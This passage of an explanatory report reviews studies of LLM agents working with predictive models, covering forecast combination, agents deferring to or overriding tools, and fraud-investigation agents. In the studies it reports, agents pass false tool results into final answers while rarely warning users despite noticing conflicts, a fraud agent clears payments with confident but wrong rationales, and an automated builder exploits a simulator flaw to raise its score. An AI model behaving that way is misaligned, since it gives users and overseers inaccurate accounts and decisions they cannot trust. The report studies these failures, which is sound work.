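| 0.71 | 0% | 10.0 | 11.1 |

If the two forecasts' errors are independent, the best weight for the worse forecast is 34%, which reduces the standard deviation of the error from 10 to 8.1. That weight falls to zero when the correlation ρ between the errors reaches σ₁/σ₂, here 0.71. At higher correlations the best weight is negative, which is risky in practice because small mistakes in estimating ρ change it a lot. A plain average of the two forecasts is worse than the model alone once ρ exceeds 0.37.

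An agent that sees the model's forecast before making its own will probably repeat many of the model's errors. Asking for the agent's forecast first should make the two sets of errors less correlated, but they may still be closely related if both forecasts come from the same sales history. More generally, combining forecasts is unlikely to help much when they rest on largely the same information, according to *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022).

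Wang and colleagues also describe the long-standing puzzle that simple averages often beat weights that should be better in theory. One reason is that a company has to estimate the weights from past errors, and it may not have many. If the true correlation between the errors is 0.5 and the company has 25 past cases, its estimate could easily be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.7. The apparent best weight on the agent would then range from 30% down to 2%, even if the company knew the standard deviations of both sets of errors exactly.

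### Meehl's broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) gives the classic argument for sometimes ignoring a formula. In its example, a formula reliably predicts whether a certain professor will go to the cinema on a given evening. Today it predicts that he will go, but he has just broken his leg. The formula has no variable for broken legs because they are too rare to appear in its data, so anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the prediction.

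The argument applies only when the formula doesn't already account for the fact and the fact is nearly conclusive. A customer's call to report that a thief has her card is a broken leg for a fraud model whose inputs don't include the call. A shop's closure for repairs is another example if the demand model forecasts normal sales there. An agent that reads messages and notices may be the only part of the system that receives this information.

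Meehl doubted that people could reliably recognise real exceptions. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded in *Clinical versus actuarial judgment* (1989) that clinicians who were free to depart from a formula found too many exceptions and overturned more correct predictions than wrong ones. Grove and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, reviewed 136 comparisons in medicine and psychology. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and human judgement was substantially better in only 6% to 16% of the studies. Most of these comparisons tested human judgement against a formula, rather than testing whether people improved the formula's answer by revising it. They also predate language models, so how often agents override a model has to be measured separately.

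The number of mistaken exceptions a company can afford depends on how much each one costs. Suppose 10 of a bank's 10,000 daily payments are frauds that the model would let through but that a customer's message reveals. The agent catches all 10, but it also sees an exception in 1% of the other payments and blocks about 100 honest ones. Only 9% of its overrides are right, but at the costs used above they save $5,000 and cost $2,500, so they are worth making. If the agent sees false exceptions in 2% of payments, the cost rises to about $5,000 and cancels the savings.

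An agent has less room for error when it adjusts a demand forecast. If an unnecessary adjustment does as much harm as a justified one does good, the agent has to be right more than half the time for its adjustments to help. An agent that can always find a reason why this month is special probably won't be right that often.

### Rules, trained combiners and free-form judgement

An agent can find and judge the evidence while software combines it using a fixed rule. Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, built an agent that works this way on prediction-market questions. The agent chooses a quantitative model and calculates a base probability. It then looks for facts that the model leaves out, drops or merges those that overlap, and gives each remaining fact a multiplier. The software multiplies the base odds by these multipliers, as in Bayes' rule.

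On questions from the prediction market Polymarket, this agent, running on GPT-5.4, had a Brier score of 0.1225. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. An agent using the same language model that searched the web and judged freely scored 0.1342.

Much of the benefit seems to come from the base probability. On 369 questions about whether a value would cross a given level, the base probability alone scored 0.0980, and adding the agent's evidence improved the score only to 0.0938. Two forecasting models that used only the past series scored about 0.124. A language model that reviewed the agent's multipliers for stock questions after the event judged that 73% pointed in the right direction. The agent overstated the effect of a fact much more often than it understated it, the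 same fault that Meehl's followers found in clinicians.

Cao and colleagues also removed parts of the procedure one at a time. The score worsened from 0.0764 to 0.0817 without the check for overlap with the model, and to 0.0815 when the agent combined everything in prose. Both changes are in the expected direction, but the test covered only 37 events.

*LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) restricts the language model further. The model rates one piece of evidence at a time and never gives an overall forecast. A formula combines its ratings with a starting probability, using only one item from each group that shares a source. In a detailed test, this method had a Brier score of 0.206, compared with 0.269 when the language model read all the evidence together and answered freely. Giving the free-form version the same starting probability and averaging two of its answers improved its score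 only to 0.250.

The starting probability mattered most. Without it, the formula scored 0.281, worse than free-form judgement. When the formula counted every item from a shared source, calibration error rose from 0.088 to 0.158. For two of the five language models in the study, the Brier score was about the same with either method. Four of the five were their makers' smaller or faster versions. Opus and Sol gave near-exact answers in Shao and colleagues' test, which suggests that the leading models might gain less from such a formula, at least when they know how the evidence overlaps.

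A trained combiner learns the weights from past cases. For fraud, it could be a small logistic regression,

log new odds = a + b × log model odds + d × e,

where e is 1 if the agent found the evidence and 0 if not. Suppose the model is calibrated and the new delivery address is evidence it hasn't used, found in 50% of frauds and 5% of honest payments at every score. The regression should then learn b = 1, a ≈ −0.64 and d ≈ 2.94. A new address raises the log odds by a + d = 2.30, which multiplies the odds by 10. The absence of one lowers the log odds by 0.64, which roughly halves the odds. If the model has already used the evidence, d should come out near zero. Nobody has to work out the overlap in advance, because the past outcomes reveal it.

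A trained combiner is the best choice for a bank with thousands of confirmed frauds, provided the bank ran the agent on those cases without showing it the outcomes. An agency with 40 real deals can't estimate the combiner's weights reliably, and would do better to keep the model's price unless the agent finds a fact that isn't in the model's inputs.

Free-form judgement needs no past cases, and one study suggests it can beat a simple average. Ren and Wang (2025), in *Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?*, used the European Central Bank's quarterly survey of professional forecasters, which covers euro-area inflation, economic growth and unemployment. They gave the language model Qwen the experts' forecasts and the actual values for the previous three quarters. They told it to favour accurate experts, correct for experts who react late and consider recent trends. Qwen replied with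 a single number.

One year ahead, Qwen's percentage errors were about 11% smaller than those of the simple average. They were about 23% smaller for growth and 6% smaller for unemployment, with no clear difference for inflation. Two years ahead, the overall advantage was smaller and not statistically significant. When Ren and Wang removed any one of the three instructions, the one-year advantage shrank to between 3% and 4% and was no longer significant. DeepSeek, another language model, did somewhat better than the average one year ahead and somewhat worse two years ahead, but neither difference was significant at the usual 5% level.

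The comparison doesn't include a trained combiner, which is the alternative that matters most to a company with good records. Qwen could also go beyond the experts' forecasts by following the trend, so some of its advantage may come from forecasting rather than weighting. Its answers also depended on irrelevant wording. When the prompt gave it an optimistic outlook, it predicted noticeably higher growth around turning points, while an average of the same forecasts would have stayed the same.

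A more serious problem is that Qwen's training data may have contained the answers. The survey began in 1999, the prompt named the date of each forecast, and the training data probably included text about the recession of 2009. Ren and Wang don't check for this. A fair test would use only quarters after the training data ends, and with four surveys a year, collecting enough of them would take a long time.

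## Whether the agent judges the model's output or repeats it

An agent that always repeats the predictive model's output is exactly as accurate as the model. To do better, it must sometimes override the model and correct more errors than it introduces. Chen and Bibi's design relies on this judgement, but experiments published in 2026 suggest that many agents exercise little of it.

### Four outcomes behind one accuracy figure

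An agent is right to follow a predictive model when the model's output is correct, and wrong to follow it when the output is incorrect. It is right to override the model when it replaces an error with the correct answer, and wrong to override it when it replaces a correct answer with an error. Suppose a fraud model is right on 900 of 1,000 difficult payments. One agent follows the model on every payment, and another overrides it on 100 of them.

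| Outcome | Agent that always follows | Agent that overrides 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly followed | 900 | 850 |
| Wrongly followed | 100 | 50 |
| Rightly overridden | 0 | 50 |
| Wrongly overridden | 0 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

The accuracy figure doesn't show that the second agent finds half of the model's errors. As before, a missed fraud costs $500 and a blocked honest payment costs $25. If the agent's correct overrides all stop frauds and its wrong ones all block honest payments, the overrides save $25,000 and cost $1,250. If the correct ones all release honest payments and the wrong ones all release frauds, the overrides save $1,250 and cost $25,000.

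Let r be the share of cases the model gets right, s the share of those correct outputs that the agent spoils, and c the share of the model's errors that it corrects. The agent's accuracy is then

r(1 − s) + (1 − r)c.

If a model is right a fraction r of the time, and the agent corrects a fraction c of its errors but spoils a fraction s of its correct outputs, the final accuracy is higher than r only if c/s is greater than r/(1 − r). With a model that is right 90% of the time, the agent has to correct more than 9% of the errors for every 1% of correct outputs it spoils. With a model that is right 99% of the time, an agent that spoils 1% of the correct outputs has to correct 99% of the errors just to match the model's accuracy.

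*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines "overreliance" and "underreliance" by whether a person using a language model got the desired outcome. That works for questions with a definite answer, but a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was right. An agent may be right to let through a payment with a calibrated 2% chance of fraud even if the payment turns out to be fraudulent. A bank therefore needs to count outcomes over many cases. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) does this for a fraud agent, counting how often its changes to the classifier's verdicts correct an error and how often they add one.

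### An agent that repeated a graph model

In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) measured how often an agent simply adopts a predictive model's output. Their model was a graph neural network, which classifies an item from its own features and those of the items linked to it. They trained it on a citation graph of about 169,000 research papers to sort papers into 40 subjects, then kept it fixed during the test.

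The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight language model. It read each paper's title and abstract and could make up to six tool calls. One tool returned the graph model's label with a confidence figure. Another returned an anomaly score, described as higher when the graph model was more likely to be wrong. A third estimated the probability of a link to another paper.

Across three groups of papers, the agent's answers matched the graph model's 97.6% to 99.2% of the time, but matched those the same language model gave without tools only 17% to 37% of the time. In 83% of queries, the agent made a single call, read the label and answered without looking at the warning score. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) similarly warns that agents with unreliable partners may run redundant tests while ignoring informative signals from their routine work.

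Agreement with the graph model rose from 60% for a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to 97% at 3 billion and 98% at 7 billion. Almost all of the increase came between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and it probably improved accuracy, although Wang and Vemuri present the trend as a warning. The 1.5-billion-parameter agent was 12 to 28 percentage points less accurate than the graph model, while the two larger agents were about as accurate as the graph model.

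Two language models from other developers repeated the graph model's answers less often. Given the same English prompt, Mistral-7B agreed with the graph model 53% of the time and OLMo-2-7B 60%, compared with 98% for Qwen2.5-7B. Departing from the graph model's answers lowered their accuracy. Mistral-7B got 32% of the papers right and OLMo-2-7B 36%, while the graph model got 49%.

The near-total deference may therefore be partly specific to Qwen2.5, a 2024 model family that is far weaker than today's leading models. The prompt also told the agent to gather evidence with its tools before answering, which explains why it called the graph model but not why it stopped after one call. The result also held on a dataset of Wikipedia articles about computer science, where agreement was 96% to 100%. But sorting articles by subject is quite different from scoring payments or forecasting demand.

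### The oracle gap and the gates that tried to close it

To estimate how much accuracy the agent lost by deferring to the graph model, Wang and Vemuri ran two other versions of the agent. One had no tools, and the other could look up the subjects of up to ten linked papers, where the training data included them. They then calculated the accuracy of an imaginary oracle that picks the right answer whenever any of the three versions gave it. The oracle gap is the oracle's accuracy minus that of the agent with the graph model.

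| Share of linked papers in the same subject | Graph model alone | Agent with graph model | Agent with linked papers' subjects | Agent without tools | Oracle | Oracle gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 30% | 29% | 13% | 16% | 41% | 12 points |
| 30% to 70% | 44% | 44% | 40% | 20% | 62% | 18 points |
| 70% or more | 71% | 71% | 81% | 42% | 93% | 22 points |

The gap in the last row was only 12 points for the 3-billion-parameter agent. It widened to 22 with the larger language model, which made better use of the linked papers' subjects, while the graph model stayed the same.

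The gap overstates what better judgement could have gained, because no real agent knows the answer in advance. Suppose a fraud model is right 90% of the time and someone adds a coin toss as a second opinion. An oracle that picks the correct answer whenever either one gives it would be right 95% of the time, even though the coin carries no information. Part of the gap also comes from a missing tool, because the agent with the graph model couldn't look up the linked papers' subjects and the other version could.

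Wang and Vemuri then tried to close some of the gap with a gate, a rule outside the agent that selects which answer to use. If a paper's labelled neighbours mostly shared a subject, the gate used the answer based on their subjects. Otherwise, it used the graph model's answer. With the gate, overall accuracy fell slightly, from 48.1% to 47.5%. Accuracy rose from 71% to 83% on papers whose neighbours really were alike, but fell from 29% to 18% where they were not and from 44% to 41% in the middle group.

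A trained gate did little better, at 49.6%. It used four features: how much the neighbours agreed with each other, how much they disagreed with the graph model, the graph model's confidence and the number of links. Wang and Vemuri estimated that even the best gate using these features would recover only a sixth to a third of the oracle gap. The rest depended on differences between papers that the features didn't capture. On the Wikipedia data, the estimate was 12% to 14%. The anomaly score was not one of the four features, so it isn't clear whether the agent would have gained anything by reading it.

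*When to Trust Tools?* (2026) adds a check to language models' reasoning on maths problems, because the models accepted wrong tool results and ignored correct ones. The software pauses the model when a tool result arrives and calculates a confidence score. If the score is above a threshold, the software tells the model to accept the result and answer. If it is below, the model can use the result or ignore it. A company could apply the same check to a predictive model's output, but it would still need a confidence score that separates good predictions from bad ones.

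### False results from search, summaries and code

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 newer language models by falsifying what their tools returned. The agents answered factual questions with a web search, summarised documents with another language model's help, and solved arithmetic problems by running code. The main test used plausible false results. A search result might name Olaf Scholz, a former German chancellor, as the current one, and a summary might have one central claim changed. The code returned numbers that were off by a factor of up to two, half of them with the wrong sign.

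The researchers measured how often the false result ended up in the agent's final answer. They also measured displacement, which they call the "override rate", by calculating the same figure only for items that the language model got right without the tool.

| Tool | False results adopted | Correct answers displaced |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summaries by another language model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
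| Code | 35.5% | 33.5% |

GPT-5.4-mini, for example, solved 93% of the arithmetic problems by itself. When the code returned a false number, the agent gave up its correct answer on about half of the problems it could solve.

Yang and colleagues also gave 90 of the search questions to four stronger models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. These models adopted 49% to 59% of the false results, which displaced 33% to 40% of their correct answers. The figures are rough because each model answered each question only once with false results. For Sonnet 5, the true displacement rate could plausibly be between 14% and 55%. Developers have since released stronger models, which may adopt fewer false results.

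Many agents passed on a result even after flagging a problem with it in their reasoning. When two Qwen reasoning models adopted a false number in arithmetic runs, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of cases and contained the correct number in 73% and 64%. Some of those conflicts were only about formatting or rounding. Across all 14 models, 4.2% of the final answers that adopted a false search or code result warned the user. Without Muse Glimmer, which gave most of the warnings, the figure was 1.5%. A company that reads only the final answers would miss nearly all of these conflicts.

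In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) found the same split between checking an answer and using it. They asked twelve open-weight models, in separate trials, to judge a proposed answer and to solve the problem with that answer in view. On logic puzzles, the models adopted 93% to 100% of the wrong answers that they had correctly rejected when asked to judge them. Wrong answers were also more persuasive when the model already considered them likely. If an agent and a fraud model tend to miss the same fraudulent payments because they look ordinary, the agent will be a poor check on the model.

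### When following the model is the right policy

Following the model's output is often the best policy available to an agent. Suppose a predictive model is right 95% of the time, an agent is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. Only the model is right in 28.5% of cases, and only the agent is right in 3.5%, so when exactly one of them is right, it is the model 89% of the time. Unless the agent can recognise the exceptions, it should always follow the model.

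Wang and Vemuri's agent had good reason to defer to the graph model, because without tools it was less accurate than that model in every group of papers. The case for deferring is probably even stronger with business records, since Garnelo and Czarnecki's language model did much worse than classical methods at reading tables. Its reasoning either described its answer as a guess or gave rules that its predictions didn't follow. An agent that overrides a fraud model after rereading the same features will probably make the decision worse, even if its reason sounds sensible.

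This argument also limits what we can conclude from Yang and colleagues' main figures. The agents had good reason to expect correct results, since search engines are usually right about simple facts and computers rarely get arithmetic wrong. An agent that sensibly followed such tools every time would have adopted 100% of the plausible false results.

Kawada and Kellis worked out when consulting a source helps. Let G be the agent's accuracy without the source, and let c and s be the shares of errors corrected and correct outputs spoiled, as before. Consulting the source raises the agent's accuracy if the source's own accuracy r exceeds

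(G − c) / (1 − s − c).

Suppose an agent corrects 20% of a predictive model's errors and spoils 5% of its correct outputs. If the agent is right 60% of the time by itself, the model has to be at least 53% accurate to be worth consulting. If the agent is right 85% of the time by itself and corrects and spoils outputs at the same rates, the model has to be at least 87% accurate. Consulting a model that is 80% accurate therefore raises the first agent's accuracy from 60% to 80% but lowers the second's from 85% to 80%. In both cases, the company would do just as well with the model alone.

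Kawada and Kellis prove that when a source helps on some cases and harms on others, no rule based only on the source can be best. If an agent simply repeats the model's output, it neither corrects the model's errors nor spoils its right answers, and the formula reduces to r > G. Such an agent should consult the model on exactly those kinds of case where the model is more accurate than the agent.

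An agent should defer less to a model when it has reason to doubt a particular result. A company can test for this by changing only one thing in a case, such as the model's stated reliability. It can also add a decisive fact that the model lacks, like the broken leg in Meehl's example, or replace the prediction with an absurd one. An agent that judges the model's output will usually agree with it on ordinary cases and disagree on the altered ones, while an agent that only repeats the output will agree on both.

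Yang and colleagues also found signs of blind deference. They attached reliability ratings to false search results and told six models to take the ratings into account. The models adopted 73.7% of results rated 0.95 and 71.5% of those rated 0.10. Agents also adopted 12.6% of search results that gave an unrelated answer, such as "11" as the name of the German chancellor.

Six models adopted 40.2% of false numbers returned by the code tool, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same output. The two conditions differed in other ways, including access to the tool, so the gap may not be due only to where the numbers came from. Still, it suggests that the models could have found the right answers if they had not trusted the tool's output.

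Chen and Bibi recommend that a predictive model return its confidence, its most important features and a range along with the prediction, so that the agent can reason better. That seems sensible, but the small effect of the reliability ratings suggests that many agents wouldn't use this information much. The software therefore also needs a rule for low-confidence predictions.

### Algorithms and human experts

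Agents might defer to predictive models because they favour algorithms in general. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) tested this in two ways in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*. They first asked eight language models from 2023 and 2024 to rate their trust in human experts and in algorithms on a scale from 1 to 100. On average, the models rated human experts 5 to 31 points higher. The researchers then showed the models ten past predictions by an expert and ten by an algorithm, with the outcomes, and asked them to bet $100 on one of the two. One predictor was right 90% of the time and the other 50%.

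Most of the models now favoured the algorithm. The smaller ones bet on it about two-thirds of the time even when the expert was much more accurate. In January 2026, the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4 models, which were much better at picking the stronger predictor. A slight preference for the algorithm remained, but it could have been due to chance. The newer models' average trust ratings were close to neutral, although they now rated the algorithm above the expert more often than the reverse.

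Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Human aversion?*, had GPT-4 combine two numerical predictions into one. When both sources made errors of similar size, labelling one as human reduced the weight GPT-4 gave it by about 1.5 percentage points compared with an unlabelled source. Labelling it as machine learning made no clear difference. Neither label had a significant effect on GPT-4's stated trust in the sources, even though the human label changed the weights. A company that wants to know how much its agent relies on a predictive model should therefore calculate this from the agent's decisions instead of asking the agent.

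### Getting an agent to check

Yang and colleagues tested three additions to the prompt with six models. The additions told the agent to compare tool results with its own knowledge, to verify conflicting results with further tool calls, or to disclose conflicts to the user. The table gives the share of false results the agent adopted, with accuracy on correct results in brackets.

| Instruction | Web search | Summaries | Code |
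|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% (94.2%) | 39.0% (68.1%) | 40.2% (99.8%) |
| Compare | 67.6% (90.9%) | 29.3% (63.7%) | 31.2% (100.0%) |
| Verify | 70.0% (94.2%) | 35.2% (69.9%) | 30.4% (99.9%) |
| Disclose | 72.0% (93.3%) | 38.0% (66.4%) | 38.6% (99.9%) |

Telling the agent to compare results reduced adoption of false results most for search and summaries, but it also made the agent reject good results. The instruction to verify did almost no harm, so it is worth including, but the agents still adopted 70% of the false search results. Further training didn't work much better. The most consistent method, which trained models to prefer answers that resist false results, cut adoption by at most 4.7 percentage points.

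A prompt that helps in one test may not help in another. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked language models to find security flaws in code using notes from a code-analysis program. Some notes falsely said that a safety check was present. When the prompt presented such reassurances as claims to verify, DeepSeek's chat model found 82% of the flaws, up from 64%. On new code, the same change raised the figure only from 38% to 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

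Moving the check into a separate call worked better. A first call compared each note with the code, and the main call then received a list of the notes that the code contradicted. In a preplanned test on new code, Liu and Gao found that this raised DeepSeek's detection rate from 54% to 66% when the notes were falsely reassuring, and did not reduce its accuracy when the notes were true. A second model, qwen-plus, improved from 78% to 84%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

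Liu and Gao also found that agents are less likely to question reassurances than alarms. False reassurances reduced the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, but false alarms about missing checks did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the eleven model configurations. An alarm seems to prompt the language model to look at the relevant line, where it finds the check, while a reassurance seems to make it less likely to look. If fraud agents behave the same way, they will investigate high scores and accept low ones, so they will catch more of the fraud model's false alarms than of the frauds it misses. The bank would prefer the opposite, because a missed fraud costs far more than a false alarm.

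A fraud score is harder to verify than a note about code, because it contains no statement that the agent can look up. Calling the fraud model again with the same inputs only returns the same number. The agent needs other information to check the score, so it might compare the inputs with the bank's records or ask the customer about the payment. Almost all of the bank's payments get low scores, so it can't check every one this way, but it could check large payments where the agent has found a fact that the model doesn't use.

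## Fraud: scoring, investigating and blocking transactions

When a customer pays $500 to an online electronics shop, the bank's fraud model scores the payment in a fraction of a second, and fixed rules then deal with the clear cases. For example, if the scores are calibrated probabilities of fraud, the bank might release every payment that scores below 1% and block every payment that scores above 50%.

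An agent investigates payments with intermediate fraud scores. It reads the customer's recent transactions and messages, compares the device and address with earlier ones, and writes up its findings with a recommendation. A rule, an analyst or the agent then releases or blocks the payment. If the bank suspects a crime, it may also have to notify the authorities.

### Why the agent comes after the score

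The main reason is speed. *SAGE* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that one call to a commercial language model takes 5 to 30 seconds. An investigation needs several calls in a row, so it can easily take minutes, while a shopper at a till expects an answer within a few seconds. The bank may be able to hold a transfer until the agent finishes, but with a card payment it has to decide provisionally, for example by approving the payment and blocking the card later if the agent finds fraud.

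Cost matters too. The Fraud Investigation Assistant in *FIA Framework* (Shuster, Zloof and colleagues, 2025) reads an average of up to 250,000 tokens (word fragments) per case. At an assumed $1 per million tokens, 250,000 tokens cost 25 cents, so investigating all 10,000 of the bank's daily payments would cost $2,500, while investigating 100 would cost $25.

Most of the $2,500 would be wasted, because an investigation saves money only if it might change the decision. At the earlier costs of $25 for a false alarm and $500 for a missed fraud, a payment at the threshold, with a 4.8% chance of fraud, costs about $24 on average whether it is blocked or released, so a perfect investigation would save that much. When the chance of fraud is 0.1%, releasing the payment costs only 50 cents on average, and when it is 90%, blocking the payment costs only $2.50. The payments most worth investigating are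 those near the cost threshold, which may be far from a score of 0.5.

*Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) describes the same order of work, but none of the 18 fraud studies it surveys clearly reports how long a decision takes or how much it costs.

### An agent that did worse than the score

Rahil Sharma's *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* compares an agent's verdicts with the score it started from. The data come from PaySim, which simulates mobile-money payments using patterns from a real service. Of its 6.4 million transactions, 8,213 (0.13%) are fraudulent.

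PaySim has a flaw that makes fraud too easy to find. In 99.45% of the frauds, the change in the sender's balance matched the payment amount almost exactly, compared with 21.3% of the honest payments. With the sender's balances as features, the classifier reached an average precision of 0.998. Average precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, averaged over thresholds that catch increasing shares of the fraud, so 1 is perfect. Sharma removed the balances because the pattern is unlikely to exist in real fraud, and average precision fell to 0.768.

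The classifier was an XGBoost model with 300 trees. In training, each fraud counted about 774 times as much as an honest payment. Sharma chose the agent's cases using a version of the model with one extra feature, which measured how unusual a payment looked compared with honest ones. Sharma drew 30 frauds and 30 honest payments from those that this version scored between 0.2 and 0.8.

The agent ran on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from 2024, and had four tools for gathering evidence. These returned the details of the payment, the score with the five features that influenced it most, the links between the accounts involved, and the distances to the most similar known frauds and honest payments. The agent had to use at least two of the tools before giving a verdict of fraud, not fraud or escalate, with a written rationale.

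The agent got 39 of the 60 cases right, or 65.0%. Labeling every payment with a score of at least 0.5 as fraud got 43 right, or 71.7%. The agent never chose to escalate a case. It overrode the classifier eight times, correcting two errors and replacing six right answers with wrong ones, all with coherent rationales.

In one case, the agent cleared a fraudulent cash withdrawal of 411,566.70 in the simulator's currency. The amount was in the 94th percentile for withdrawals, and the account it went through had a zero opening balance and had received money from nine different senders. The classifier gave the withdrawal a score of 0.677, and the two most influential features both pointed towards fraud. In its rationale, the agent described the score as the strongest evidence and the nine senders as possibly suspicious, but it cleared the payment because the nearest honest example was at a distance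 of 0.014 and the nearest fraud was at 0.072.

The agent relied on these distances in all eight overrides, but they are weak evidence. If the honest examples are more numerous or more alike than the frauds, the nearest honest example will usually be closer than the nearest fraud, even when the payment is fraudulent.

The nine senders pointed towards fraud, and they were new information because this version of the classifier had no features for the links between accounts. Sharma is therefore not quite right to argue that the agent could hardly beat the classifier because all the agent's tools drew on the same model and features. Link information can improve detection. In a separate test with artificial fraud rings, a classifier without link features caught 30 of 39 fraudulent payments and one with them caught all 39, although payments from the same rings could also appear in the training data.

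Because the agent never escalated a case, Sharma devised a rule for doing so. A case goes to a person if the agent disagrees with the classifier and the score is at most 0.35 or at least 0.65. The rule sent two of the 60 cases to a person, including the withdrawal, and the agent had been wrong on both. On the remaining 58, the agent was right 39 times (67.2%). The classifier alone would have been right 41 times, so even with the rule the bank would have done better without the agent. Sharma wrote the rule after looking at these same cases and calls it exploratory.

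### The same overrides at a realistic fraud rate

Half of the 60 cases were fraudulent, but fraud is far rarer among the payments a bank would send to an agent. In a similar range of scores in the PaySim test data, 184 of 103,165 payments (about 0.18%) were fraudulent. The difference matters because all eight of the agent's overrides cleared payments that the classifier had flagged. These were six of the 30 frauds and two of the 30 honest payments.

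The following calculation is not in Sharma's paper. Suppose the agent behaves the same way on 100,000 payments from the band. About 180 are fraudulent, and the agent releases a fifth of them, which adds 36 missed frauds. It also releases one in 15 of the 99,820 honest payments, which removes about 6,700 false alarms. The agent is then cheaper than the 0.5 threshold unless a missed fraud costs more than about 185 times as much as a false alarm. If a missed fraud costs $500 and a false alarm costs $25, the ratio is 20, and the agent saves the bank about $150,000 before its running costs.

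Eight overrides are far too few to rely on. The 95% confidence intervals run from 8% to 39% for the share of frauds released and from 1% to 22% for the share of honest payments spared. Using the extremes of both intervals, the break-even ratio could be anywhere from 12 to 1,600.

Despite the saving, the agent may have been no better than chance at choosing which payments to clear. The classifier's 43 right answers imply that it flagged 13 more frauds than honest payments. If it flagged 20 frauds and 7 honest payments, for example, the agent cleared 30% of the flagged frauds and 29% of the flagged honest payments. The saving comes from blocking fewer payments, and a higher threshold would do that without an agent.

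A threshold of 0.5 makes little sense for this classifier. The withdrawal's probability is about 0.3% after dividing the odds by the weight of 774, but the paper treats its uncorrected score of 0.677 as the probability. The same correction gives probabilities of 0.03% to 0.5% for scores from 0.2 to 0.8, which fits the observed rate of 0.18%. At costs of $500 and $25, the bank should release all payments in this range without investigation.

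The withdrawal is an exception because of its size. A 0.3% chance of losing 411,567 is an expected loss of about 1,100, so the bank should stop the withdrawal if a false alarm costs less than that. Neither the fixed threshold nor the agent's rationale was based on this calculation.

### An agent that can search the cardholder's history

Shuster and colleagues gave their agent far more to work with. The Fraud Investigation Assistant, which runs on GPT-5 mini, writes its own code to query the transaction database. If a payment was made 500 miles from the cardholder's home, for example, it can map the past week's purchases to see whether distant purchases are normal for that person. It keeps investigating until more evidence seems unlikely to change its assessment, then writes a report. A separate agent reads the report and decides whether the payment was fraudulent.

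The researchers tested the assistant on two simulated datasets, Sparkov and CCTD. A neural-network classifier first scored about 500,000 payments. The assistant then investigated the 1,500 payments closest to the classifier's threshold, and its verdicts replaced the classifier's. This raised F1, a measure that combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alarms that are correct, by 8.7% to 8.8%. The share of frauds caught rose from 68.0% to 74.3% on Sparkov and from 68.7% to 79.0% on CCTD. False alarms fell to about 4 per 100,000 honest payments.

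If the test payments had the same fraud rates as the full datasets, the assistant caught roughly 160 more frauds on Sparkov and 60 more on CCTD. At the price assumed above, 1,500 investigations cost about $375, or between $2 and $6 per extra fraud. That would be an excellent return for a bank that loses $500 to each fraud.

The result may not carry over to real payments, since an agent may learn to spot patterns specific to the simulator instead of signs of real fraud. The researchers had to delete the word "fraud" from Sparkov's merchant names before they could use the data. They also didn't test whether a classifier would improve as much if given features based on the same purchase history.

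The assistant's best results, F1 scores of 0.98 and 0.99, come from samples of 500 payments, half of them fraudulent. On the Sparkov sample, it wrongly flagged about 2.4% of the honest payments. At the same rate across all of Sparkov, where 0.5% of payments are fraudulent, only about 18% of the payments it flagged would be fraudulent. The assistant is much more useful on a few borderline cases than as a replacement for the classifier.

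Better evidence and a newer language model probably each explain part of the difference from Sharma's result. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), a study of money-laundering alerts, isolates the effect of evidence. A language model given little beyond the alert had an F1 of 0.41, below classical machine-learning models. Its F1 rose to 0.59 with retrieved evidence, close to that of a graph model, and to 0.62 when further checks were added.

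### Agents that build the classifier

Agents can also help to catch fraud by building a classifier instead of judging live payments themselves. In SAGE, one agent summarises the dataset, another chooses a learning method and writes the training program, and a third revises the program for up to 20 rounds. The result is an ordinary classifier, so it scores payments quickly, and the bank can test it on held-out records before using it.

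On a set of e-commerce payments, only 34% of the initial classifier's alarms were correct. The agent concluded that the classifier gave too much weight to frauds, so it cut the weight from 27.6 to 15, raised the threshold and added features. The share of correct alarms rose to 63%. The next version had a higher F1 but caught too few frauds to meet a minimum set in advance, so the software kept the previous version.

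Chen and colleagues compared SAGE with five alternatives on five datasets, and SAGE did better in 24 of the 25 comparisons. Its average rank was 1.30, better than the 2.25 for three human data scientists, but the difference was not statistically significant. On four of the datasets, including real records from a telecoms company, SAGE's F1 score was at most 0.01 higher than the data scientists' score.

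The fifth dataset was PaySim, where SAGE scored 0.997 and the data scientists 0.877. The gap probably comes from the flaw that Sharma found. SAGE's average precision was almost 0.998, the same as Sharma's classifier achieved before the sender's balances were removed. An automated search keeps whatever raises the score on held-out data, whether it is a real sign of fraud or a flaw in the simulator.

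Real records can contain similar traps, such as a field that staff fill in only after confirming a fraud. A bank that lets agents build its classifier therefore still needs someone to check which features the classifier relies on and whether their values exist when a payment is made.

### A deployment at a Singapore bank

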